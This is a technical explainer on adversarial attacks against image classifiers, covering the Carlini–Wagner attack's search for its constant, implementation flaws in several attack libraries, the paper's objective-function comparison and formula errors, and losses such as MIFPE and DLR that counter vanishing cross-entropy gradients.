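If all values of c above the threshold succeed, doubling finds one that is less than twice the threshold. It does not refine that value, which saves time in the L0 and L∞ attacks because they already solve a long series of optimisation problems for each image. Doubling also covers a far wider range than five rounds of binary search. It would take 24 runs to reach a threshold of 727.

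Both searches look for the smallest c that succeeds, which isn't always the one that gives the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner report that the smallest successful c gave a solution within 5% of the one from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Even the solution from the best c may be larger than the true minimum. The gap between the returned solution and the one from the best c can be smaller in practice, because an implementation that keeps the closest example from all rounds may have found a better one at a larger c.

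### What a "Carlini–Wagner attack" can mean

A thorough search for c takes a long time. When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps of Adam for each value. Most public versions of the attack do much less by default. A copy of Carlini's L2 code on GitHub tries 9 values with up to 10,000 steps each. Perceptron tries 5 values with 1,000 steps each, ARES, a library from Tsinghua University's THU-ML group, tries 4 values with 200 steps each, and the attack library Torchattacks uses a single value.

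| Version | Values of c | Steps for each | First c | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 20 | 10,000 | not stated | 200,000 |
| Carlini's L2 code | 9 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| Perceptron | 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 0.01 | 800 |
| Torchattacks | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |

Cutting the number of steps from 10,000 to 1,000 may worsen the results only slightly. Carlini and Wagner found that in 92% of cases, Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 steps. Much shorter runs need larger steps, which produce poor results according to Baidu's documentation. ARES uses a learning rate of 0.2, 40 times Perceptron's.

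ARES also has an error in its search for c. The code is meant to try a smaller c after a success, but it does so only if its stored wrong label equals the true label, which cannot happen. So c becomes ten times larger after every round, whether or not the round succeeded. With the default settings, the attack tries 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and keeps the closest adversarial example.

According to its documentation, Torchattacks leaves out the binary search to save time. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) mention the same shortcut for users of CleverHans, one of the first attack libraries, in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*.

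A fixed c can be too small for one image and needlessly large for another. Torchattacks also mishandles negative logits. To find the highest logit among the other classes, it replaces the excluded logit with zero and takes the maximum. It finds the excluded logit in a similar way. If all the logits are negative, both results are zero, and so is the margin loss. The loss then no longer moves the image towards a different label, even if the label hasn't changed.

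The confidence parameter κ can also mean different things. In Perceptron, κ makes the objective push the image beyond the boundary, but a round counts as a success as soon as the image is adversarial. With κ = 0.4 in the linear example, c must reach 0.109 for the target to gain its full lead. Any c between 0.073 and 0.109 changes the label with a smaller lead, and the search may return the resulting image because it is closer to the original.

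In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured how much such differences matter. They ran five libraries' versions of the L2 attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers, counting any wrong class as a success and allowing 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Most versions would have used far more passes by default, so they shortened the search for c to fit the limit.

The table shows how often each version succeeded at any distance, followed by its optimality score. This score compares the attack's robust-accuracy curve with the curve from the smallest perturbations that any attack in the benchmark found. A score of 100 means the attack matched those perturbations on every image.

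| Library | Undefended classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 100%, 96.0 | 99.9%, 94.4 |
| Foolbox | 100%, 95.8 | 100%, 94.4 |
| CleverHans | 100%, 95.5 | 99.2%, 95.5 |
| ART | 99.5%, 84.8 | 61.2%, 68.8 |
| Torchattacks | 100%, 65.3 | 72.9%, 84.4 |

On the adversarially trained classifier, ART's attack finds no adversarial example at any distance for nearly 39% of the images, while Foolbox's succeeds on all of them. An attack with no distance limit should always succeed, so ART's failures point to a fault in its attack rather than to robustness.

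ART's version of the attack may perform poorly partly because it uses more backward than forward passes. Cinà and colleagues found that some implementations compute the gradients of the two logits in the margin loss separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. ART's version averaged 1,524 backward and 475 forward passes on the undefended classifier, so it had fewer steps to search.

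Torchattacks' results are consistent with a fixed c. On the undefended classifier, its attack always succeeded but found much larger perturbations than the leading versions, as expected if c were too large. On the adversarially trained classifier, it failed on more than a quarter of the images, possibly because c was too small for them. Early stopping could also explain these results, because the code ends the attack on a whole batch of images if their total loss has risen since the last check. On the undefended classifier, the attack used only about 200 of the 1,000 available steps.

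The scores of the three leading versions sometimes differ too. On a third classifier, trained to resist unfamiliar kinds of attack, CleverHans scored 95.2, AdvLib 81.3 and Foolbox 77.0, although all three succeeded on every image. Scores for the L∞ attack varied even more. AdvLib's version scored 81.4 on one classifier and 0.6 on another, with a success rate of at least 99.8% on both. A high success rate therefore doesn't show whether the perturbations are close to the smallest possible.

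Papernot and colleagues advise researchers to report the version of the library and the value of every attack parameter. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, go further and recommend auditing the code before relying on it. Reporting the parameters alone isn't enough because, with ARES, a paper could correctly report "4 binary search steps" for an attack that never performed a binary search.

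Even a correct search repeats the whole descent for every value of c. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls the attack impractical for training robust models because it needs so many iterations. Later attacks avoid most of that work by not using a fixed c.

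## The seven objective functions compared by Carlini and Wagner

Searching for c only helps if a single value works for the whole descent from the original image to the boundary, and some objective functions have no such value. Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions before choosing the margin loss, and this comparison is their main evidence that the choice of objective can determine whether an attack succeeds. However, their paper has several errors in the formulas and surrounding text that affect what one can conclude about cross-entropy.

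### The formulas

Each function should be zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs the target class t. In the table, F_t and Z_t are the target's probability and logit, F_o and Z_o are the highest probability and highest logit among the other classes, and loss_t is the cross-entropy of the target, −log F_t. The function softplus(a) = log(1 + eᵃ) is a smooth version of max(a, 0).

| Function | Formula as printed | Computed from | Zero or less when |
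|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −loss_t + 1 | probabilities | F_t is 0.37 or less (the wrong way round) |
| f2 | max(F_o − F_t, 0) | probabilities | the target has the highest probability |
| f3 | softplus(F_o − F_t) − log 2 | probabilities | the target has the highest probability |
| f4 | max(0.5 − F_t, 0) | probabilities | F_t is 0.5 or more |
| f5 | −log(2F_t − 2) | probabilities | never (the logarithm is undefined) |
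| f6 | max(Z_o − Z_t, 0) | logits | the target has the highest logit |
| f7 | softplus(Z_o − Z_t) − log 2 | logits | the target has the highest logit |

The added constants, 1 and log 2, only shift a function so that zero becomes the threshold. They don't change its gradient.

The cat photograph from the first section, with "dog" as the target, shows how the functions behave. Its logits were 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for bird. The smaller perturbation left the label as "cat", and the larger one changed it to "dog".

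| Image | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 | f6 | f7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.17 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.39 | undefined | 2 | 1.43 |
| Smaller perturbation | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.15 | undefined | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Larger perturbation | 0.34 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | undefined | 0 | −0.10 |

Five of the functions decrease as the image gets closer to being classified as "dog", and are zero or negative once it is. As printed, f1 increases instead, and f5 is undefined.

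f4 can demand more than it needs to. With ten classes, the target can win with a probability of 0.4, but f4 keeps pushing until it reaches 0.5. f2, f4 and f6 stop at zero. f3 and f7 continue to fall beyond the boundary, though not by much, since f7 can never go below −0.69.

### Results on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner combined each function with three ways of keeping pixels valid: the tanh change of variables, clipping inside the objective, and projected descent, which clips after each step. They tested all 21 combinations on 1,000 random instances, searching over 20 values of c each time. They ran the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but reported only the MNIST results, because the functions ranked in the same order on both.

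The table gives the average L2 distance with the tanh method, followed by the share of attacks that succeeded. These distances can be compared with each other, but apparently not with those reported for the finished attacks, which seem to use a different scale.

| Function | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
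| f3 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f6 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The margin loss, f6, did best, with f7 and f5 close behind. The comparison covered nine cases, pairing three kinds of target with three methods of keeping pixels in the valid range. In eight of them, f6 had the smallest average distortion of the functions that always succeeded. In the ninth, the averages for f5 and f7 were smaller by 0.01.

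The differences between f5, f6 and f7 are small and may be partly due to chance. The caption of the printed table mentions standard deviations, but the table omits them. The first version of the paper, from August 2016, includes them, and for f6 with the tanh method the standard deviation was about a third of the mean. With 1,000 instances, that makes the standard error about 1% of the mean. If the spread was similar in the final experiment, the 2% gap between f6 and f7 for random targets could easily be noise, and the 3% gap between f6 and f5 is borderline. The first version tested untargeted attacks, where f5 and f6 tied at 1.11 with the tanh method, but f6 did worse than both f5 and f7 with projected descent.

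For f6, changing the pixel method affected the results more than switching to f5 or f7 did, mainly because clipping inside the objective did worse than the other two methods. With random targets, the average was 3.47 for tanh, 4.11 for clipping inside the objective and 3.41 for projected descent. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, recalls that each component of the attack, including the "complicated tanh-based box constraint", improved the results by about 5%. The table doesn't support this for tanh, which did slightly worse than projected descent on random and hardest targets. He now thinks that the attack was too complicated and that plain projected gradient descent is better because it is simpler.

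### Why f2's lower average is misleading

f2 is a much worse objective than f6, because it failed on 56% of the instances with random targets. Its average distance for those targets is lower, 3.22 against 3.47, but the averages include only successful attacks.

Suppose a good attack succeeds on four images with distances of 2, 3, 5 and 8, an average of 4.5. A weaker attack succeeds only on the first two, with distances of 2.4 and 3.6. Its average is 3, although it does worse on every image.

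The results for different targets show the same effect. With f6, the average distance triples from the easiest target to the hardest, as expected, but with f2 it falls from 4.55 to 2.93. Harder targets can't need smaller perturbations. An image presumably counts as a success for the hardest target only if the attack reached all nine wrong digits, so the 18% of images that remain are unusually easy to attack.

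A fairer comparison would count each failure as an infinite distance and use the median. For random targets, the median would be finite for f6 but infinite for f2, which fails more than half the time.

Projected descent raises f2's success rate on random targets to 74%, but the average distance also rises to 15.06. Only part of this increase comes from harder instances now counting towards the average. With the same method, f6 averages 3.41 over all instances, so its average on any 74% of them can be at most 3.41/0.74, or about 4.6. If both attacks faced the same instances, f2's perturbations were therefore on average more than three times as large as f6's on the instances where f2 succeeded.

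### The flat start of probability-based objectives

The three functions that often failed, f2, f3 and f4, all depend directly on probabilities. A class's softmax probability barely changes while another class has a much larger logit.

Suppose only two classes matter and the target's logit is g below the other class's. The target's probability is then 1/(1 + eᵍ), and it rises at a rate of F_t(1 − F_t) as the gap closes. This rate is 1/4 at the boundary, where g is 0, but only about 0.0000008, or roughly 2⁻²⁰, at a gap of 14. Until the target's probability reaches 0.5, f4 equals 0.5 minus that probability, so it falls at the same rate.

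Carlini and Wagner measured the target's logit along a straight line from the original image to an adversarial example, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The logit was mostly linear along this path, with a correlation above 0.9. They conclude that the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at first and steep near the boundary. The probability depends on the gap between the target's logit and the other logits, but this gap and the target's logit will usually change together.

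Carlini and Wagner's condition for plain L2 distance requires c to exceed 1 divided by the objective's slope at the original image. If each unit of distance narrows the logit gap by one, a slope of 2⁻²⁰ there means that c has to be about a million. Near the boundary, the slope has risen to about 1/4. The gradient of the objective term, scaled by c, is then roughly 260,000, compared with 1 for the distance term, and descent becomes overly greedy. A value of c that balanced the two terms near the boundary would leave the attack stuck at the original image.

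Their measurements fit this account. When they tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average constant for f4 was 10⁶. But if this is an arithmetic mean, a few very large constants could dominate it, so a typical image may have needed a much smaller one.

Squaring the distance removes this condition, but f4's flat start is still a problem. Suppose an attack makes a change of size δ, so the squared distance is δ², and the gap is 14 − 7δ, so the image reaches the boundary at δ = 2. The table shows how plain gradient descent behaves with small steps. Slopes are per unit of δ, and the last column gives the ratio of the objective's pull to the distance's pull just before the boundary, using the value of c in the fourth column.

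| Objective | Slope at the original | Slope at the boundary | Smallest c that reaches the boundary | Relative pull at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f4 | 0.000006 | 1.75 | 18,000 | 7,900 |
| f2 | 0.000012 | 3.5 | 9,000 | 7,900 |
| f7 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.14 | 1 |
| f6 | 7 | 7 | 0.57 | 1 |

With f4, the weighted sum is lowest at the boundary for any c above about 8, but descent gets stuck in a local minimum very close to the original image. Even with c = 10,000, it stops at δ = 0.04, 2% of the way to the boundary. The local minimum disappears only when c reaches about 18,000, and by then the objective outweighs the distance thousands of times over at the boundary. A large c does no harm in this one-dimensional example because there is only one direction to go. In an image with hundreds of pixels, it can lead the attack to cross the boundary far from the point nearest the original image.

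The example also applies to f2, because with two classes F_o is 1 − F_t, so f2 equals 1 − 2F_t, which is twice f4. The softplus in f3 changes the slope by less than a factor of two, so f3 also starts out flat.

An attacker can still succeed with these functions if the gap to the target is small. At a gap of 4, the probability's slope is about 0.018, some 20,000 times steeper than at a gap of 14. This may be why f2 and f4 reached some targets and not others, although the paper doesn't break down the results by gap. It would also fit a plot in the paper's first version. For that plot, Carlini and Wagner ran f2 without a chosen target, so the attack could move towards whichever class was easiest to reach, and they found that any c from 1 to 100 worked about equally well.

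When an objective function has a small gradient at the start of the attack, the tanh method shrinks it further. Tanh also has a small gradient at the black pixels that fill most of an MNIST image, and the two gradients multiply. This probably explains why f2 succeeded on 44% of random targets with tanh but on 74% with projected descent.

In the slides for their 2017 talk, Carlini and Wagner stress that the choice of loss function is important, but they introduce the idea with the example 1 − F_t. This has the same slope as f4 at the original image, and so the same weakness. It also reaches zero only when the target's probability is 1, although they require a value of zero or less whenever the target class has the highest probability.

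### Errors in the printed formulas

A probability is never greater than 1, so 2F_t − 2 is never positive and the printed f5, which takes its logarithm, is undefined for every image. The printed f1 has the wrong sign. Minimising it would make the target class less likely, and the original image would usually count as a success before the attack began.

Carlini acknowledges that two of the paper's equations are wrong but doesn't say which. He calls the errors fairly trivial, says that "constant rescaling fixes things", and notes that the final attacks don't use these equations. He also jokes that other functions may have worked better because he got these two wrong. He hasn't corrected the paper because he sees it as a record of what he and Wagner wrote at the time.

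The first version suggests how the errors arose. Carlini and Wagner were then studying untargeted attacks, and wrote the functions in terms of the true class s:

- f1 was −loss_s + 1, which falls as the true class becomes less likely.
- f4 was max(F_s − 0.5, 0).
- f5 was −log(2 − 2F_s), which is defined whenever F_s is below 1.

Replacing s with t and reversing the signs turns f4 into the targeted objective 0.5 − F_t. The same changes turn 2 − 2F_s into 2F_t − 2, the impossible expression in the final paper. In f1, the class changed from s to t but the sign stayed the same. This history is inferred from comparing the two versions, but it accounts for both errors.

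The natural fix for f5 is −log(2F_t), which reaches zero when the target's probability is 0.5. For the cat photograph it gives 1.48, 0.36 and −0.03. Reversing the signs inside the logarithm, to get −log(2 − 2F_t), would also make the function defined, but minimising it would lower the target's probability.

The repaired f5 equals −log F_t − log 2. This is the cross-entropy of the target minus a constant, so it has the same gradient as targeted cross-entropy. It is also closely related to f7. If L is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, then:

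−log(2F_t) = softplus(L − Z_t) − log 2

f7 has the same form, with the highest other logit Z_o in place of L. When one other class is well ahead of the rest, L is only slightly larger than Z_o, and with two classes the functions are identical. They should therefore perform almost equally well, and they did, with averages of 3.58 and 3.53 for random targets. This supports the view that the experiment used −log(2F_t), or something very close to it.

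The repair for f1 is less clear. Reversing its sign gives loss_t − 1, which is the target's cross-entropy minus a constant and differs from f5 only in that constant. The two functions would then have identical gradients and, with the same c and optimiser, would lead to the same perturbations. But f1's reported average distance is between 18% and 33% larger than f5's for every kind of target and every pixel method. Either the code for one of them computed something else, or it computed the same quantity in a numerically different way.

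The experiment can't have used f1 as printed, because that function would rarely reach the target and the experiment's f1 always did. It can't have used the first version's f1 either, because that pushes the image away from the true class but not towards any particular target. A third candidate is log(1 − F_t), which lowers the total probability of the other classes when minimised. With two classes, its slope is about 2⁻²⁰ at a gap of 14 and 2⁻¹ at the boundary, matching the figures Carlini and Wagner report for f1. But this function starts out as flat as f4, so it is hard to see why it would always succeed when f4 often failed. The formulas and results alone aren't enough to identify f1.

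### Whether cross-entropy was the worst objective

Two of Carlini and Wagner's claims about the objective functions do not fit the final table well. The first is that cross-entropy, which they note earlier papers had recommended most often, performs worst. The second is that the best and worst functions differ in quality by a factor of three.

If f1 stands for cross-entropy, then cross-entropy succeeded on every instance, while f2, f3 and f4 missed about half of the random targets. It came last only among the four functions that always succeeded. If the repaired f5 is the right reading, f5 is a second version of cross-entropy, and it came within 2% of f6 for the easiest target, 3% for random targets and 6% for the hardest. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion.

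The claim makes more sense in the first version, where f1 had the largest average distance, 2.03, compared with 1.11 for f5 and f6. Carlini and Wagner explained there that f1 is "unbounded below", so an attack can always lower it by making the classifier more confident in the wrong class. If the true class's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first version's f1 drops by another 4.6, while its f5 drops by only 0.01. Descent on f1 therefore tends to find images that the classifier gets very wrong but that are far from the original.

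Targeted cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because −log F_t can't fall below zero. Nor does it have the flat start that the final version blames for the poor results of f1 and f4. With two classes its slope is 1 − F_t, which is almost exactly 1 at a gap of 14 and 1/2 at the boundary. Neither explanation, then, applies to the kind of cross-entropy that Szegedy and colleagues minimised in 2013. (On networks with very large logits, cross-entropy can fail for a different reason, to do with rounding.)

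The results differ more sharply between two other groups of functions. f2, f3 and f4 use probabilities directly, and they start out flat and often fail. f6 and f7 use logits, and the repaired f5 uses the logarithm of a probability, which undoes the flattening by the softmax. These three always succeeded, and their results for random targets were within a few per cent of each other.

In the final table, f1's average distances are only 18% to 34% larger than f6's, not three times as large. The ratio was about three for f4 when the attack clipped pixels inside the objective. f4 then reached the easiest target every time at an average distance of 6.52, compared with 2.18 for f6. With projected descent, the ratio was nearly four.

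The first version already contained the sentence about the factor of three, although no two averages in that version differed by more than a factor of 1.8. The square of the largest ratio is 3.3, so the factor of three may originally have referred to squared distances, which the L2 attack minimises.

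## When cross-entropy gradients vanish, and the losses that avoid it

Cross-entropy can fail completely as an attack loss when a network is extremely confident. Its gradient may then be so small that the computer stores it as zero, which leaves the attack no direction to move in. The network looks robust, although it may be just as easy to fool as a less confident one.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

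The cross-entropy of the true class y can be written in terms of the logits:

−log F_y = −Z_y + log Σⱼ exp(Z_j)

The first part has a derivative of −1 with respect to the true class's logit and 0 with respect to the others. The derivative of the second part with respect to Z_i is exp(Z_i) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax probability F_i. The gradient is therefore the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class.

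Suppose three classes have logits of 8, 5 and 2, and the first class is the true one. The probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, so the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is (−0.050, 0.047, 0.002). An untargeted attack follows this gradient to raise the cross-entropy, which lowers the first logit and raises the other two. To get the cross-entropy's pixel gradient, the attack multiplies each component by the pixel gradient of the corresponding logit and adds up the results. If every component is zero, the cross-entropy's pixel gradient is zero too, however strongly the pixels affect the logits.

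Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 800, 500 and 200. The predicted class is the same, but the second class's probability falls to e⁻³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as 0, an error known as underflow. It stores the true class's probability as exactly 1, and all three components of the gradient are zero.

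*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that e^−λ underflows to zero once λ passes about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit.

Rounding can damage the gradient sooner. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. With two classes, the true class's probability therefore rounds to 1 once its logit leads by about 17. The gradient with respect to that logit, F_y − 1, is then zero, so the attack can still use the gradient to raise the wrong class's logit but not to lower the true class's.

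L∞ attacks that use only the gradient's sign can still use a tiny gradient, since 10⁻³⁰ has the same sign as 1. They have a problem when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

In a targeted attack, by contrast, the classifier's confidence in the true class doesn't weaken the gradient. The attacker lowers the cross-entropy of the target class t, and the gradient with respect to the logits is the probabilities minus the one-hot label for t. If the logits are 800, 500 and 200 and the second class is the target, the gradient is (1, −1, 0).

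That holds if the code computes the cross-entropy directly from the logits. Code that computes the target's probability first gets 0 and then has to take its logarithm. The derivative becomes infinity times zero, which is undefined. So whether a targeted attack fails on a very confident network can depend on how the programmer wrote the loss.

### How defensive distillation hid adversarial examples

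Defensive distillation made logits very large as a side effect of training. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before exponentiating. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Carlini and Wagner describe four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities.
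3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

During training, the second network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual, to compensate for the division by 100. In step 4 the division stops, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean L1 norm of 5.8 for the logits of an ordinary network and 482 for those of a distilled one, which is 83 times as large.

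Earlier attacks then failed for several reasons. One was that the gradient was zero almost everywhere. This affected Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack, DeepFool (an untargeted L2 attack that treats the network as linear at each step), and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities, which the developers of distillation had used to test their defence. For L-BFGS, this explanation presumably holds only if the probabilities are computed first, because a targeted cross-entropy computed directly from the logits would have had a strong gradient.

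Carlini and Wagner could make L-BFGS work again by replacing cross-entropy with their own objective. They also propose dividing the logits by a constant T before the softmax, which keeps the gradient from rounding to zero. Neither remedy changes the network's decisions.

JSMA still failed on distilled networks when it used logits, because it compares the rise in the target's logit with the combined change in all the others, including classes that have no chance of being predicted. In Carlini and Wagner's example, changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15. JSMA rejects the change, although the least likely class might still be far from being predicted. Distillation magnifies all variation in the logits, including these irrelevant changes. The margin loss avoids the problem because it uses only the target's logit and the highest logit among the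 other classes.

The fast gradient sign method also failed at first because of zero gradients, but dividing the logits by T did not make it succeed. Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain this, so vanishing gradients may not account for every failure.

Their own attacks, which use the margin loss, succeeded on every image. The table compares the average distances for random targets.

| Dataset and distance | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
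|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distances on CIFAR-10 by about 80%, so Carlini and Wagner understate its effect there when they conclude that it adds almost no value. The perturbations were still small, at about six brightness levels under L∞.

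The effect of temperature is stronger evidence against the defence, because a higher temperature made the old attacks fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away. In the original evaluation on MNIST, raising the temperature T from 1 to 5 cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 24%, and at T = 100 it was 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner saw a similar fall when they ran JSMA themselves. With their L2 attack, the average distance to the adversarial examples had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

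### Rescaling the logits

A later defence had the same weakness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues built in 2019. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on the cross-entropy, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry in the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

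Yu and colleagues report that the same defence had an accuracy of 81.3% without an attack. PGD with cross-entropy reduced this only to 79.1%, but PGD with the margin loss reduced it to 40.1%.

Dividing the logits by a fixed number works only if the number suits the network. In 2023, Yunrui Yu and Cheng-Zhong Xu proposed MIFPE ("minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), a loss that divides all the logits by the gap between the highest two before computing the cross-entropy. The attack treats this gap as a constant when it calculates the gradient.

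For the logits 8, 5 and 2, the gap is 3, and dividing by it gives rescaled logits of 2.67, 1.67 and 0.67. The logits 800, 500 and 200 rescale to the same values. In both cases, the gradient with respect to the rescaled logits is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09), which is far too large to underflow.

MIFPE sets the gap between the two highest logits to 1, a value its inventors chose by experiment. In 2025, Yu and colleagues looked for the gap t that would give the most accurate gradient. They did this by minimising the ratio of the largest possible rounding error to the size of the most important term in the gradient.

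In an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the size of that term is proportional to t · (1 − F₁), where F₁ is the top class's probability after rescaling. Increasing t raises the first factor but lowers the second. With two classes, the product is largest at t = 1.28, where it is 0.278. At MIFPE's value of t = 1, it is 0.269, or 3% lower. With nine wrong classes tied for second place, the product is largest at about t = 2.1, where it is 43% larger than at t = 1.

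Yu and colleagues' formula for the best t also has t in the exponentials on the other side, so an attacker has to solve it numerically. They use this formula until an untargeted attack succeeds. After that, a larger t always helps until something underflows, so they choose the largest value that avoids underflow, or 1 if that is larger. For targeted attacks, they use the large t before the attack succeeds and the formula afterwards. Their new loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates t at every step.

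T-MIFPE improved little on MIFPE. In Yu and colleagues' tests of untargeted attacks on 30 models, it lowered measured robust accuracy by at most 0.19 percentage points more than MIFPE did, and it did slightly worse on both ImageNet models. This may be because t = 1 is already close to the best value, as in the two-class calculation. An error of a few per cent, or even 43%, matters little compared with a gradient shrinking by a factor of 10¹³⁰.

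Floating-point error can't explain all the advantage that Yu and colleagues report for rescaling. The margin loss contains no exponentials, so it has no probabilities that could underflow. Yet MIFPE found more adversarial examples than the margin loss on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models they tested under L∞. They suggest that the margin loss is weaker because it ignores all logits except the two it compares.

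Rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient. With logits of 8, 5 and 2, 95% of the upward push from ordinary cross-entropy goes to the second class and 5% to the third. After rescaling, the split is 73% to 27%. This more even split could help an attack even with perfect numerical precision.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein took a different approach and divided the margin by another difference between logits. In their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, Z_w is the highest logit of any wrong class, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits:

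DLR = −(Z_y − Z_w) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

An untargeted attacker maximises this quantity, which is positive only if the classifier is wrong. It is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5 for logits of 8, 5 and 2, and −300/600 = −0.5 for logits of 800, 500 and 200. Rescaling the logits therefore changes neither the loss nor its gradient with respect to the pixels. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, as with softmax.

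The margin loss does depend on the scale, since the margins of the two sets are 3 and 300. Croce and Hein note that a defender could in principle mask the margin loss's gradient too, with an extreme rescaling.

In an attack that minimises a weighted sum of distance and loss, DLR would also make the required c independent of the scale of the logits. But Croce and Hein designed DLR for fixed-budget attacks, which have no c.

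Because of its denominator, DLR can improve even when an attack moves the image further from misclassification. If the logits change from (8, 5, 2) to (8.5, 5, −1), the true class's lead grows from 3 to 3.5, but DLR still rises from −0.5 to −0.37 because the denominator grows from 6 to 9.5.

For logits of 8, 5 and 2, where the first class is the true one, the gradient of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss with respect to the logits is (−0.083, 0.167, −0.083), so the attack puts as much weight on lowering the third logit as on lowering the true class's logit. The gradient of the margin loss is (−1, 1, 0), which gives the third logit no weight.

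When the second and third largest logits are equal, DLR is −1 regardless of the true class's logit. Moving the logits from (8, 2, 2) to (3, 2, 2) brings the image much closer to the decision boundary but does not improve the loss, so the attack first has to separate the two wrong classes.

DLR's denominator favours images for which the true class and one wrong class have nearly equal scores and the third-ranked class scores much lower. Croce and Hein argue that this is an advantage because it biases the attack towards changing the decision. In their tests, DLR was about as good as the margin loss overall and failed less badly on its worst models. However, Yu and colleagues found DLR weaker than the margin loss on all 30 models they tested.

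DLR also needs at least three classes. The targeted version needs four, because it replaces Z₍₃₎ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. If it kept Z₍₃₎, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the true class ranked first and the target third. The loss would then be constant at −1, and its gradient would be zero.

### Margins in logits and in probabilities

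Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, point out that the margin is the sum of two cross-entropy terms. The untargeted term is −log F_y, which grows as the true class becomes less likely. The targeted term is log F_w, which grows as the strongest wrong class becomes more likely. Written in logits, with L as the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials, they are:

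−log F_y = L − Z_y

log F_w = Z_w − L

Adding L − Z_y and Z_w − L cancels L and leaves Z_w − Z_y, which is the margin without its cut-off. For logits of 8 (class y), 5 (class w) and 2, the two terms are 0.05 and −3.05, which add up to −3.

Their gradients add up in the same way. The untargeted term contributes (−0.050, 0.047, 0.002) and the targeted term contributes (−0.950, 0.953, −0.002), which sum to (−1, 1, 0). On a confident network, the targeted term therefore supplies almost all of the margin's gradient.

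Xie and colleagues propose using the margin between probabilities, F_w − F_y, instead. Its gradient combines the same two terms, but their weights change during the attack. The untargeted gradient is weighted by F_y and the targeted gradient by F_w.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the wrong class's logit with two classes. The first column gives the wrong class's lead over the correct class, which is negative until the attack succeeds.

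| Lead of the wrong class | Untargeted cross-entropy | Targeted cross-entropy | Margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.000000002 | 1 | 1 | 0.000000004 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.000000002 | 1 | 0.000000004 |

Untargeted cross-entropy gives small gradients before the label changes, while targeted cross-entropy does so afterwards. The probability margin gives small gradients both before and after the change. With logits of 800, 500 and 200, its gradient vanishes completely, as does that of untargeted cross-entropy.

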